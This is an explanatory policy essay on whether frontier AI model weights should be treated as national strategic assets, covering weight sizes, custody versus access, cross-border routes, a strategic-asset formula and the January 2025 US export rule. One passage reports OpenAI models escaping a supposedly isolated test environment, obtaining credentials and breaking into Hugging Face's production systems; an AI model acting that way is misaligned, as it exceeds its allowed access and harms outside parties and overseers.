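# Should frontier model weights be treated as national strategic assets?

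## What model weights are and how a capability can leave a country

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model acquires in training. The model's architecture, a piece of code much smaller than the weights, fixes the order of the calculations. Anyone who has the weights, the architecture and enough computing power can run the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. In late 2026 the term covers the newest versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, and a few others.

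Governments at first left control of model weights to the companies that made them. In January 2025 the United States issued the first export control on weights, then withdrew it in May before its main obligations took effect. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department regulated access instead, telling Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign national could use its two most capable models. China published a draft of its own restrictions in October 2026. These measures rest on the premise that frontier weights are a strategic asset, meaning something that matters enough to national power, and that the market handles badly enough, to need attention from the top of the state. Testing that premise requires knowing what weights physically are and how the file, or the ability it carries, can reach another country.

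### What is in the file

A language model processes text as short fragments called tokens. To produce each token, the program converts the text so far into numbers, multiplies them by the weights in layer after layer, and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The weights get their values from training. The developer starts with random values, has the model predict the next token in a vast quantity of real text, and after each batch adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the predictions better. The developer then trains the model further on set tasks, rewarding good answers. After that, the weights stay fixed until someone trains the model again.

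Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is the clearest example of how large model weights are, because anyone can download it. Moonshot AI's own description of the model, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights in a four-bit format, which comes to 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each. The software developer Willison (2026) reported a total of 1.56 terabytes when Moonshot put the files online on 27 July 2026. Scaling factors and parts that need higher precision presumably account for the difference. The files would fit on a two-terabyte drive for a home computer, and a ten-gigabit connection would carry them in about twenty minutes.

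The makers of the leading American models do not disclose the models' sizes, so outsiders estimate them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates size from scores on factual questions, because a model with more weights can retain more facts. It fits a curve to 93 models whose sizes are public and puts a group that includes GPT-5 Pro and Grok-4 at around two trillion weights, give or take a factor of about three. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) uses how well models have memorised popular texts and gives only lower bounds, 433 billion weights for Claude Opus 4.6 and 111 billion for GPT-5.4. Newer models have since replaced all of these. A reasonable guess for the best closed models is a file of one to several terabytes.

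The size of a weight file is also a poor guide to what the model can do. *JFinBench* (2026), a test built on Japanese finance exams, found that scores among open models generally rise with the number of weights. Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot made by training K3 further, scored 3.5 points higher than K3 with the same number of weights, and a DeepSeek model outscored three rivals that have about twice as many.

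### Cheap to copy, expensive to make

Running a model takes far more equipment than storing it. K3 uses only about 104 billion of its weights for any one token, but the set changes from token to token, so the chips must hold the whole file in memory. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the team behind a widely used program for serving models, recommends eight of Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips and warns that the model barely fits in one such server. Hyperstack, a cloud company that rents out chips, ran it on 32 older H100 chips at $64 an hour, and the model was responding eleven minutes after the software started. A year at that price costs about $560,000, which a mid-sized company could afford. But one installation serves a limited number of people, so a state that wanted the model for its whole civil service would need many more chips.

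Training is usually measured in compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into making the model, and the threshold that appears most often in rules is 10^26 operations. An H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, so 100,000 of them would need twelve days to reach the threshold at peak speed, which no real training run sustains. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a University of Surrey study of frontier AI and national dependence, reports that a cluster of that size costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws 130 to 180 megawatts. It also reports that the cost of the final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, is hundreds of millions of dollars for a 2026 model, and should pass $1 billion for single runs by 2027. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates in *Our latest work* that Anthropic's spending on computing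 in the third quarter of 2026 is nearly $10 billion, though that covers serving customers as well as training.

Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that large training runs no longer give a lasting lead, and points to DeepSeek's R1 model, with a reported training cost of under $6 million in January 2025. That figure leaves out the experiments that came before the successful run. But Woodward and Rogoyski cite research which found that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months, so a model that cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023 could cost single-digit millions in 2026. Frontier models are getting more expensive to train, while matching any earlier level of performance is getting cheaper. Grogan's stronger claim, that open models have caught up for good, has not held, as the gap below shows. For a government,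 this means the weights are worth most when they are new.

### Custody, access and who has what

Two kinds of possession matter throughout the debate. Custody means holding the weights file, and access means sending prompts to a model that someone else runs. A company with closed weights keeps custody, on servers it controls or approves, and sells access. A company with open weights publishes the file, so anyone who downloads it has custody. Open weights can still come with restrictions. Willison notes that Moonshot avoids calling K3 open source because its licence requires any hosting business with more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months to sign a separate agreement. On the day K3 was published, OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, was already offering it from seven providers.

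A provider can cut off access to a model it hosts overnight, but it cannot withdraw weights that someone else holds. This is why Grogan calls open weights the instrument that gives a government the most control. Whoever holds the weights can also retrain the model and, in doing so, remove its maker's safeguards.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic set every new record on Epoch AI's combined index of capability from August 2025 to June 2026, and all three keep their best weights closed. SpaceXAI, the American company that makes Grok, also holds closed weights. The strongest open weights come mostly from China, where Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Xiaomi publish theirs. Outside China and the United States, the main publisher of strong open weights is Mistral, in France. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January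 2026. The lag was longer on cyber tasks, at six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. It can also be very short on particular tasks. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) records that K3, on release, came second only to Claude Fable 5 in a test of office tasks.

Most of the computing power for frontier AI is also in the United States and China. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, puts their combined share at 90 percent. That figure comes from Epoch AI's May 2025 count of large chip clusters, which found about three quarters of the capacity in the United States and 15 percent in China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, from October 2026, instead tracks chips through customs records and estimates that since 2022 about 72 percent have gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. That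 combined share is lower, at about 82 percent, but the change of method may explain the whole difference.

Both counts are based on where the chips are located. Ownership is more concentrated. The same group estimates that five American companies hold 71 percent of the world's AI computing power. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, reports that American and Chinese firms operate over 90 percent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. Ninety percent is a fair round figure for the share the two countries' firms control, but a little high for the share located in the two countries.

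### Six routes across a border

The simplest way for a capability to leave a country is for the developer to publish the model's weights, which anyone can then download, including foreign governments. K3 left China this way in July 2026.

In a licensed deployment, the developer or a cloud partner installs a copy of the weights in a data centre abroad and runs the model there under contract. The weights are then in another country, although the local customer may never handle them. Epoch AI's list of planned clusters includes a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI as its user. If OpenAI serves its best models from there, their weights will be stored in the Emirates.

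Weights are stolen when an intruder or insider copies the file from the developer's machines without permission. Unlike a theft of uranium, this leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than twenty people from industry, government and research what mattered most in AI security. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets ranked first in importance, and tamper-resistant hardware to hold weights ranked eighth. Several of the authors disclose that they work for a company that sells security testing to AI developers, and the ranking reflects opinions about priorities, not how often thefts occur.

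When a model is offered as a paid service, a customer abroad can send it prompts over the internet and get answers while the weights stay with the provider. A foreign state can exploit a model's capabilities through this kind of access. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Anthropic's coding agent in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, and it concluded with high confidence that the group was sponsored by the Chinese state. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and that a small number of the intrusions succeeded. The group did not have the weights and depended on accounts that Anthropic could close.

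Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another. A developer with access to a stronger model collects many of its answers and adjusts its own model's weights until that model answers in a similar way. The stronger model's weights never leave the country. The copy is weaker because it picks up mainly what the questions drew out, and the copier still needs chips and a decent model to start from. But the copier then has its own set of weights, which nobody else can switch off.

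Independent development means that a company or government abroad trains its own model on its own chips, without needing anything from the original. Published research and staff who move between countries help. In South Korea, a government-backed consortium led by SK Telecom trained a model of 519 billion weights in about 73 days on at most 1,536 Nvidia chips. In June 2026, CNAS counted 21 national projects to train models from scratch, more than double the number at the end of 2024. None had reached the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a determined state can always build last year's model.

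### A rule on the file and a rule on the service

These routes matter for law because a government has to choose which of them its rule covers. Anthropic publishes no weights and sells access to its models in many countries. Suppose the United States required a licence to send those weights abroad and did nothing else. A customer in Paris would notice no change as long as the model ran on servers in the United States. The US government had not generally treated foreign use of a US-hosted service as an export. The rule would apply to Anthropic, any cloud partner that wanted to load the model in a foreign data centre, and perhaps foreign employees who handle the weights.

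A licence requirement on the service affects a different and much larger set of people. The June 2026 order covered Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and applied to any foreign person anywhere, including a customer in Paris, foreign nationals living and working in the United States, and at first the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody, including Americans. International access to Fable, the more widely used of the two, resumed on 1 July. As far as anyone has reported, the weights did not move during this period.

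The same two rules would work the other way round for Moonshot. If Beijing had required a licence for Moonshot's own service in August 2026, foreign customers could have switched to another company already hosting K3, or rented chips and run it themselves. To prevent this, a rule on the file would have had to come before 27 July.

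## What makes an asset strategic, and the argument applied to weights

Whether China should have stopped Moonshot from publishing K3 depends on what makes an asset "strategic", a word people use loosely. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset*, write that advanced AI has moved from commercial software to a technology that people view as a strategic national asset. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, observes that leaders increasingly treat frontier models this way. Both describe how officials now think, and officials have misapplied the word before. In 1990, when Japan was challenging American industry, the US government set up a panel to name the country's critical technologies. The panel gave no criteria, so its list rested on the judgement of 13 people from government and industry.

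In *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, Ding and Dafoe (2020) use that episode to show why calling an asset "strategic" requires a test, and they provide one.

### Three factors, multiplied

On their definition, an asset is strategic when a nation can secure its welfare against rival states only if the top of its government attends to that asset. They put this as a rough formula:

Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

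Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness, which is high for freight transport and low for high fashion. An externality is an effect on people other than those who make a decision, so the decision-makers tend to neglect it. For example, a company that does basic research cannot charge everyone who later profits from it, so it does less of it than the country would want. Nationalization, in this formula, is the degree to which the neglected effects fall on one nation and not on its rivals, and does not refer to state ownership.

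Because the factors are multiplied, a low value on any of them makes the product low. If each factor runs from 0 to 1, the product can never exceed the smallest one. The M240 machine gun is essential to an infantry platoon, but most countries can build or buy one, so it needs no special high-level attention. Nuclear weapons may also score low where a government already gives them all the attention they need, because the formula measures the attention an asset needs but would not otherwise get. Weights could therefore be vital and still not count as strategic if their developers already guarded them as well as the nation would want.

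Ding and Dafoe describe three ways in which firms, or single branches of a military, fall short, which they call strategic logics. The cumulative logic applies where entry is expensive and experience builds on itself, so early leaders stay ahead. Chinese defence firms, for example, trailed the top makers of aircraft engines even with state support. The infrastructure logic applies where an asset's benefits spread through the whole economy or military, far beyond what its maker can charge for. Radar could have benefited the whole German military, but the navy kept its early work from the air force. Two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected incoming British bombers, but no fighters went up to meet them. The dependency logic applies where a good has few suppliers and few substitutes, so an adversary can cut it off. In the First World War, Germany needed nitrates for explosives,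 but the British blockade stopped it from importing them from Chile, which produced almost 80 percent of the world's supply.

### Hard cases

Oil fits all three logics. A few large producers dominate the industry, oil improves almost every part of an economy or an army, and a supplier can withhold it. Japan relied on the United States for 80 percent of its oil before the American embargo of 1941.

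Rare earths, metals used in magnets for motors and missiles, mainly fit the dependency logic. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, put China's share of world refining at roughly 90 percent. How well an asset fits this logic can change. In the 1940s, some countries also worried about their supply of uranium ore, until it proved plentiful and widespread.

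A fighter engine is strategic because of the knowledge that goes into making it. Ding and Dafoe cite research on a similar case, the stealth fighter, which found that much of the know-how exists only in the collective memory of organisations. A rival cannot get it through licences, stolen blueprints or even kidnapped engineers. A published algorithm may be very important, and its author may capture little of the benefit, but its nationalization score is close to zero because rivals can read the paper.

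The scores below are illustrative judgements on a scale from 0 to 1, and readers who disagree can change them and multiply again. Ding and Dafoe use only 0 and 1.

| Asset | Importance | Externality | Nationalization | Product (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil, for an importing state | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| Fighter engine | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.44 |
| Refined rare earths, for an importing state | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.43 |
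| Closed frontier model at release | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.34 |
| Published algorithm | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Open-weight model, once public | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| The same closed model a year later | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

A closed frontier model scores fairly high on the day of its release. American and Chinese companies make nearly all such models. The United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn't try to build its own frontier AI* lists France, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, India and Switzerland as countries that have invested billions without matching the leading American or Chinese models. The externality score is lower than for oil because the developer has strong reasons to guard the weights itself.

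A year after a frontier model appears, a foreign state can probably download an open model that is as good. The best open models trail the closed frontier by four months on average. The leading open model on cyber tasks is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that it scores where the closed frontier stood about half a year earlier. The longest estimate comes from *How far behind are open models?*, which compares models across 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. These figures are averages, though, so a closed model could keep an edge on a particular task for longer.

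Steel also lost strategic value, over several decades. Once production methods became standard, the early leaders' advantage faded, and the United States became more willing to make concessions in steel trade disputes. Weights lose their strategic value faster, at a rate that depends on what other countries do. If the restrictions that China drafted in October 2026 stopped Chinese companies from publishing their best models, a year-old American model would keep more of its strategic value.

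Judged as a strategic asset, an open-weight model resembles a published algorithm. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from the fact that developers lose control of a model once they publish it. The publisher's country may still gain influence. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models went from under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026, and that Singapore builds its national model on Alibaba's Qwen. But Singapore already has the Qwen weights it uses, so Beijing can withhold only later versions.

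Custody and access also differ under the dependency logic. Ding and Dafoe apply that logic to goods a country must keep buying, and exclude finished technologies such as stealth aircraft. A French company that sends prompts to an American server depends on a supply that can stop. If the company had the weights on its own machines, a cutoff would deny it only upgrades.

Stealing weights is like stealing a finished engine that can be copied without limit, but the thief does not learn how to build the next one. The developer's lasting advantage therefore lies in its staff, chips and methods, which produced the weights. Ding and Dafoe leave open whether single items or whole sectors should be called strategic, but their history shows that labeling a whole sector can backfire. In 1986 the United States treated the entire machine-tool industry as strategic and negotiated limits on exports from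 Japan and other countries, although many of the tools were standard products that several countries made. The limits held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain, who were reducing American dependence on Japan.

### The argument in five premises

The case for treating frontier weights as a national strategic asset runs as follows:

1. Holding the weights gives a state a large advantage.
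2. Developers left alone protect the weights too little or share them too widely.
3. One state's gain is largely a rival's loss.
4. The state can deny the weights to rivals for a useful time.
5. The costs of doing so are smaller than the gain.

Premises 1 to 3 roughly match the three factors in the formula, and premises 4 and 5 cover what it leaves out. Ding and Dafoe warn against jumping from identifying a strategic asset to adopting an industrial policy for it, because waste, lobbying and badly chosen favourites can do more harm than the market failure did. Premise 4 depends on how quickly rivals catch up by other routes, and premise 5 depends on how controls affect users, allies, open research and cooperation on safety.

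### Whether the weights give a large advantage

The best evidence for premise 1 comes from hacking tests. In July 2026 the British and American government institutes that test AI models published a joint assessment of K3, and Woodward and Rogoyski report its results. One test used 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses, while the most capable closed models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Another test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished it in six or seven.

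The testers ran the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, so the results are a better guide to what a state with custody of the weights could do than to what an ordinary customer can do. According to the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the US National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos by June 2026 to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, with Anthropic engineers embedded in the agency. Anthropic remained a private company, so a state can get this advantage without owning the weights.

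In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the philosopher Ord (2025) gives a reason to think that the weights will matter less. Developers can improve results by training a bigger model or by using more computing on each task. Ord considers a future in which training stays near the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, while computing per task grows a hundredfold. A thief would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-sized model, which falls about fourfold a year, and would still have to pay for the computing at every use. As a rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in computing per task improves results about as much as a fivefold increase in training. A hundredfold increase would therefore be worth roughly 25 times as much training, and a thief would not get that gain from the weights alone.

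Half of this scenario has not happened, since the cost of the largest training runs has kept rising steeply. The other half matters mostly to a thief who wants to serve millions of customers. An intelligence agency with a few hundred targets can afford to spend heavily on each one, and Ord accepts that a user could apply enormous computing power to a few important tasks. The argument does show that weights are worth much more to a state with plenty of chips than to one without them.

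Graylin and Rosenwasser object on economic grounds, comparing AI to electricity and arguing that national success will depend on how widely and safely industry adopts it, whichever laboratory is ahead. Ding and Dafoe tend to agree. They consider the infrastructure logic the most important for AI, and point out that earlier technologies of this kind took decades and many complementary inventions to deliver their benefits. This is a strong objection to the idea that holding the best weights makes a country rich, but it does little to weaken the hacking evidence, because an intelligence agency can put a new model to work quickly. Premise 1 therefore holds for military and intelligence uses while the model is new, provided the state has chips and skilled operators.

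### Whether developers protect too little or share too much

A company that loses its weights loses a product that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so it has good reason to protect them. The nation may lose more. Gekker and colleagues warn that a rival with stolen weights could erase potentially years of technological advantage, and the company would not bear all of that loss. Given the lags above, months is a better estimate than years, but the nation's loss would still exceed the company's, and that difference is the externality in the formula.

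Willingness to pay may not be enough either. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that companies may need government help to stop determined states from stealing weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that governments also hold classified intelligence about attackers that developers do not see. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, the political scientist Arnold (2025) relies on an April 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which likened the laboratories' security to Swiss cheese and described attacks costing under $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre.

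The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, so Arnold's view that Chinese intelligence probably already has access to weights is a guess. The lack of confirmed cases is weak reassurance, because a thief leaves the original in place. Firmer evidence of weak defences came in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski recount how several OpenAI models, in what the company believed was an isolated test environment, obtained credentials and broke into the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Nobody stole weights, but a leading developer had misjudged how well it had sealed its own systems.

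Opponents of regulation reply that companies already want to keep their work from China. Arnold answers that no commercial firm can hold off a determined state alone, and the RAND finding supports him. This half of premise 2 is sound. It directly justifies help with security, such as shared intelligence and audits of data centres. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* asks for such help, and regards the models that companies use internally before release as the main target. A company could accept this help without any change in the legal status of its weights.

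The claim that developers share too widely is less well supported. Anthropic offered Mythos only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. Developers who publish open weights do share them with everyone, but that may be a benefit. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that open models spread AI capabilities through the economy and help people find and fix security flaws sooner.

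Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, contends that open weights discourage investment in frontier models, because a company cannot easily recover the cost of something its rivals give away. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) disputes this. Spending so far supports Ball's critics. Graylin and Rosenwasser expect the largest cloud companies to spend roughly $725 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, when open models were a few months behind closed ones. Ball could still be right if investors lose patience.

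### Whether one state's gain is a rival's loss

Premise 3 is plainly true in espionage. If the National Security Agency finds a way into a Chinese network, China is worse off. Arnold goes much further, fearing that if China were first to build artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities), it would gain a strategic monopoly on global power. Such a monopoly would require a lasting lead, and the lags so far have been short.

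Many other effects cross borders. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for software flaws, found a critical one in the SQLite database engine before attackers could exploit it. Woodward and Rogoyski present this as a success for defenders. It also helped defenders in China, since software all over the world uses SQLite. Graylin and Rosenwasser make a similar case about the economy, arguing that free models and falling prices spread the gains so widely that no nation can keep a windfall for itself.

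A criminal group with stolen weights could attack hospitals in either of two rival countries, without the legal and commercial limits that restrain a developer. Preventing that theft would be a public good for both governments, so it would score low on nationalization. Ding and Dafoe accept that such things can deserve a government's attention even though they are not strategic. The case for securing weights therefore holds even without premise 3, which the case for denying them to other countries requires.

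Part of the rivalry comes from the controls themselves. The Cairo Review describes Chinese analysts who see the American government's ties to its laboratories as proof of militarization, and American analysts who see Chinese laboratories as effectively nationalized. Each view strengthens the case for more control at home. Premise 3 is strongest when a military or intelligence service uses a model offensively, and weak for most customer uses of the same model. Both kinds of use rely on the same weights, so a rule on the weights cannot separate them.

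### Five forms of the status

If an American company has just trained a new closed model, treating its weights as a "strategic asset" could mean several things, and people who favour one often oppose another.

If the weights are a licensed export, the company still owns them and can sell access from its American servers. It needs a licence to send the file abroad or to let some foreign employees handle it, because the law can treat a release to a foreign national inside the country as an export. The Biden administration took this approach in January 2025, and China's October 2026 draft would apply it to Chinese weights. This approach disrupts the business least and rests on premises 3 and 4.

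If the model is a controlled service, the government decides who may send it prompts, as in the June 2026 order. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes a later framework that the administration had not published by mid-October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence institute RUSI, accepts that some frontier models warrant security attention but objects that a small group is deciding who gets access, on terms nobody else can see. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also supports a power to block releases, but on different grounds. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that he wants binding tests before release, like those for medicines. A model that failed them would be unavailable to Americans as well.

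Arnold proposes treating the most dangerous models as state secrets, accessible only to people with clearance, with government-audited data centres, federal vetting of staff and continuous security training. Less risky models would face safety evaluations and disclosure rules, and the state would enforce secrecy for their weights. Low-risk models would stay largely unregulated. The proposal relies on premise 2 and would leave little room for public sales of top-tier models.

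State property means that the government owns the weights, or enough of the company to control them. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a 50 percent public stake in the large AI companies, and Trump administration officials have held preliminary talks about shares or profit-sharing. Sanders's plan would put the stake in a public fund, so it rests on a view about who should get the profits, which none of the five premises addresses. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* describes how a government project could gain control without buying anything, by taking so much of the available computing power that nobody else can train a frontier model. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), rejects both full ownership and equity stakes because officials would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches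 to support. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation.

A national champion stays privately owned and gets favours such as contracts, electricity and early access to chips. The Cairo Review expects the United States to move towards something like its defence industry, with private owners, security clearances and government priority in a crisis. Arnold would add public money for security, as a joint investment. The cumulative logic supports this form because a country may want its leading firm to stay ahead of foreign ones. The firm does that partly by selling abroad, so export limits work against this goal. Ding and Dafoe found the same conflict in chipmaking equipment, where American firms held about half the world market and stood to lose Chinese sales to European and Japanese competitors. In June 2026 the Commerce Department's order took a leading American developer's two best products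 off the market, both at home and abroad.

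## Weights as a licensed export: the US rule of January 2025

American officials have worked out the licensed export in more detail than the other four forms. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that grants export licences, issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) on 13 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of the rule concerns chips, but it also put model weights on the US control list. Nobody ever had to comply with the rule, so we don't know how the weights control would have worked in practice. The text still matters because it sets out which weights a state might control and who may hold them. China's October 2026 draft uses the same computing threshold.

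### How export law reaches a file

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The department's detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations, cover information as well as goods, so emailing a controlled engineering file from the United States to an office in Berlin is an export.

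Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and its intended use. The Commerce Control List gives each sensitive item a five-character number. BIS created 4E091 for model weights. The 4 stands for computers and the E for "technology", which in export control law means the information needed to develop, make or use something. Items without an entry on the list are classed as EAR99, and exporters can send them to most countries without a licence.

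Classifying weights as "technology" also affected who could work with them inside the United States. A company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil makes a deemed export to that person's home country, a rule that does not apply to compiled software. An American laboratory would therefore have needed licences for many of its own engineers, so BIS exempted permanent regular employees of companies based in the United States or in a group of close allies. A Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of an American laboratory could have kept working with the weights, but a foreign researcher visiting for a month would not have been exempt.

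The regulations do not apply to published information, meaning information that anyone can get and pass on. A scientist who posts a paper online needs no licence, even if engineers in a rival state read it. The same exemption covers weights, so a company that could not send its weights to a firm in Dubai could lawfully have published them for anyone to download.

### What 4E091 covered

The entry covered the weights of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS explained the count using a single-layer model with N weights. Each training example takes 2N operations to make a prediction and 4N to work out how to correct the weights, so D examples take 6ND operations. The same formula roughly estimates the count for a language model if N is the number of weights used for each token and D is the number of training tokens. With a trillion weights and 50 trillion tokens, the total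 is 6 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^13, or 3 × 10^26.

A developer might have tried to stay under the threshold by distilling a larger model into a smaller one. BIS therefore added a rule that applied when more than ten percent of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model. The developer also had to count the operations spent generating that data and, if the source model was itself unpublished, the operations spent training it. Suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10^25 operations, 15 percent of them on answers from its own unpublished model, which took 9 × 10^25 to train. The total is at least 1.3 × 10^26, so the new model needs a licence.

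The entry excluded open weights. BIS knew of no open-weight model above the threshold and judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for the time being. It gave the example of small research groups that study safety, and small firms that build translation tools on open models. Anyone could also train an open model further without bringing it under control, as long as the extra training stayed below 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the original total, whichever was higher. (The preamble puts the first figure at 2 × 10^25, but the control list entry is the operative text.)

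The rule was also meant to exempt closed models weaker than the best open model from licensing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model worse than one they could download for free. In its press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), BIS promised this exemption even for closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

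The legal wording of this exclusion did not quite match its purpose, because it compared training operations rather than abilities. A closed model was exempt from control if its training took fewer operations than the most efficient published methods would need to match the best open model. Suppose an open model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations performs as well as a closed one trained with 3 × 10^26. Matching the open model takes at most 5 × 10^25 operations, so the closed model stays under control even though anyone can download its equal. The exclusion would have helped less as open developers became more efficient.

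BIS also claimed authority over some models trained abroad. Under a foreign direct product rule, US regulations cover an item made in another country if American technology or equipment was used to make it. The January 2025 rule extended this to closed models above the threshold that were trained on advanced chips subject to US export controls, such as Nvidia's data-centre chips. A French company with such a model would have needed an American licence, or an exception, to send its own weights to a customer in India.

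### Why weights, and why compute

BIS feared that the next generation of models would help people without specialist training make chemical or biological weapons, and would support hacking and military operations. It chose to control weights because the other parts of a model are often public or easy to reconstruct, while training new weights takes thousands of advanced chips. It also wanted to keep models' safeguards in place, which are easier to remove for someone who has the weights.

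BIS called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for what a model can do. It cited research showing that performance depends largely on the number of weights, the amount of data and the amount of compute. It also cited a general consensus that more compute improves a model if the architecture stays the same. Developers set a compute budget before training, so a company would know by then whether it was about to make a controlled item. BIS accepted that better measures might appear and said it would consider them.

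The US rule set the threshold at 10^26 training operations because weights below that level were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered comparable models. The US government planned to refuse most licence applications for weights above the threshold from outside a group of allied countries. A single diversion could give a terrorist organisation permanent use of a model, and further copying would be hard to stop.

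BIS expected only to delay rivals' access to these abilities. It assumed that increasingly powerful models would keep appearing abroad, and argued that a licence requirement would give officials time to understand each generation and develop safeguards before the weights spread. It sized the allowances for approved foreign data-centre companies to keep them about twelve months behind the chip clusters needed for the most advanced models, which suggests how long a delay it had in mind. The much shorter lag of today's open models shows how little time a control on closed weights alone can provide. It does not show that the rule would have failed, because the rule's chip limits never applied.

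The rule imposed no new restrictions on prompts sent from abroad, which BIS presented as an advantage.

### One model, several hosts

Suppose the rule had taken full effect and an American company had a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold. Suppose also that no open model had been trained with nearly as many. The company's model would fall under 4E091, and sending its weights to any country would require a licence unless an exception applied.

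The company first wants a Dutch cloud firm to host the model in Amsterdam. The Netherlands was one of 18 places on BIS's allied list, along with nine other EU members, Britain, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. BIS chose them because their governments had taken steps to prevent diversion and their firms were likely to use AI in line with American interests. An exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization lets the company send the file without applying for a licence.

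The exception came with conditions on storage. The regulatory text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), requires the data centre to meet the US government's strictest cloud-security standard for unclassified data, with a yearly check by an outside assessor. The server rooms cannot have windows. The weights must sit on devices that hold no other organisation's data, and nobody who has worked for the Chinese government or military can enter unescorted. The operator must also limit how fast data can leave through each connection to the weights. Any connection fast enough to leak the whole file within six months must be a narrow, well-defined interface. For a file the size of Kimi K3's, this covers any connection faster than about 100 kilobytes a second. A busy chat service would exceed that speed, but answering prompts is one of the narrow uses the text allows.

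It is unclear whether these conditions applied in Amsterdam. As worded, the exception applies them to every facility, but the separate guidelines for approved data-centre operators require them only outside the allied group.

Next, the company wants to host the model in Abu Dhabi. The United Arab Emirates was not on the list, so the outcome depends on who will hold the weights.

| Who holds the weights, and where | Outcome under the rule |
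|---|---|
| Dutch firm, Amsterdam | No licence, if storage meets the conditions |
| American firm, Abu Dhabi | No licence, if storage meets the conditions |
| Emirati firm, Abu Dhabi | Licence needed, refusal likely |
| Emirati firm's subsidiary, Amsterdam | Licence needed, refusal likely |
| American firm, Shanghai | Licence needed, refusal likely |
| American firm in the US, answering prompts from Abu Dhabi | No licence |

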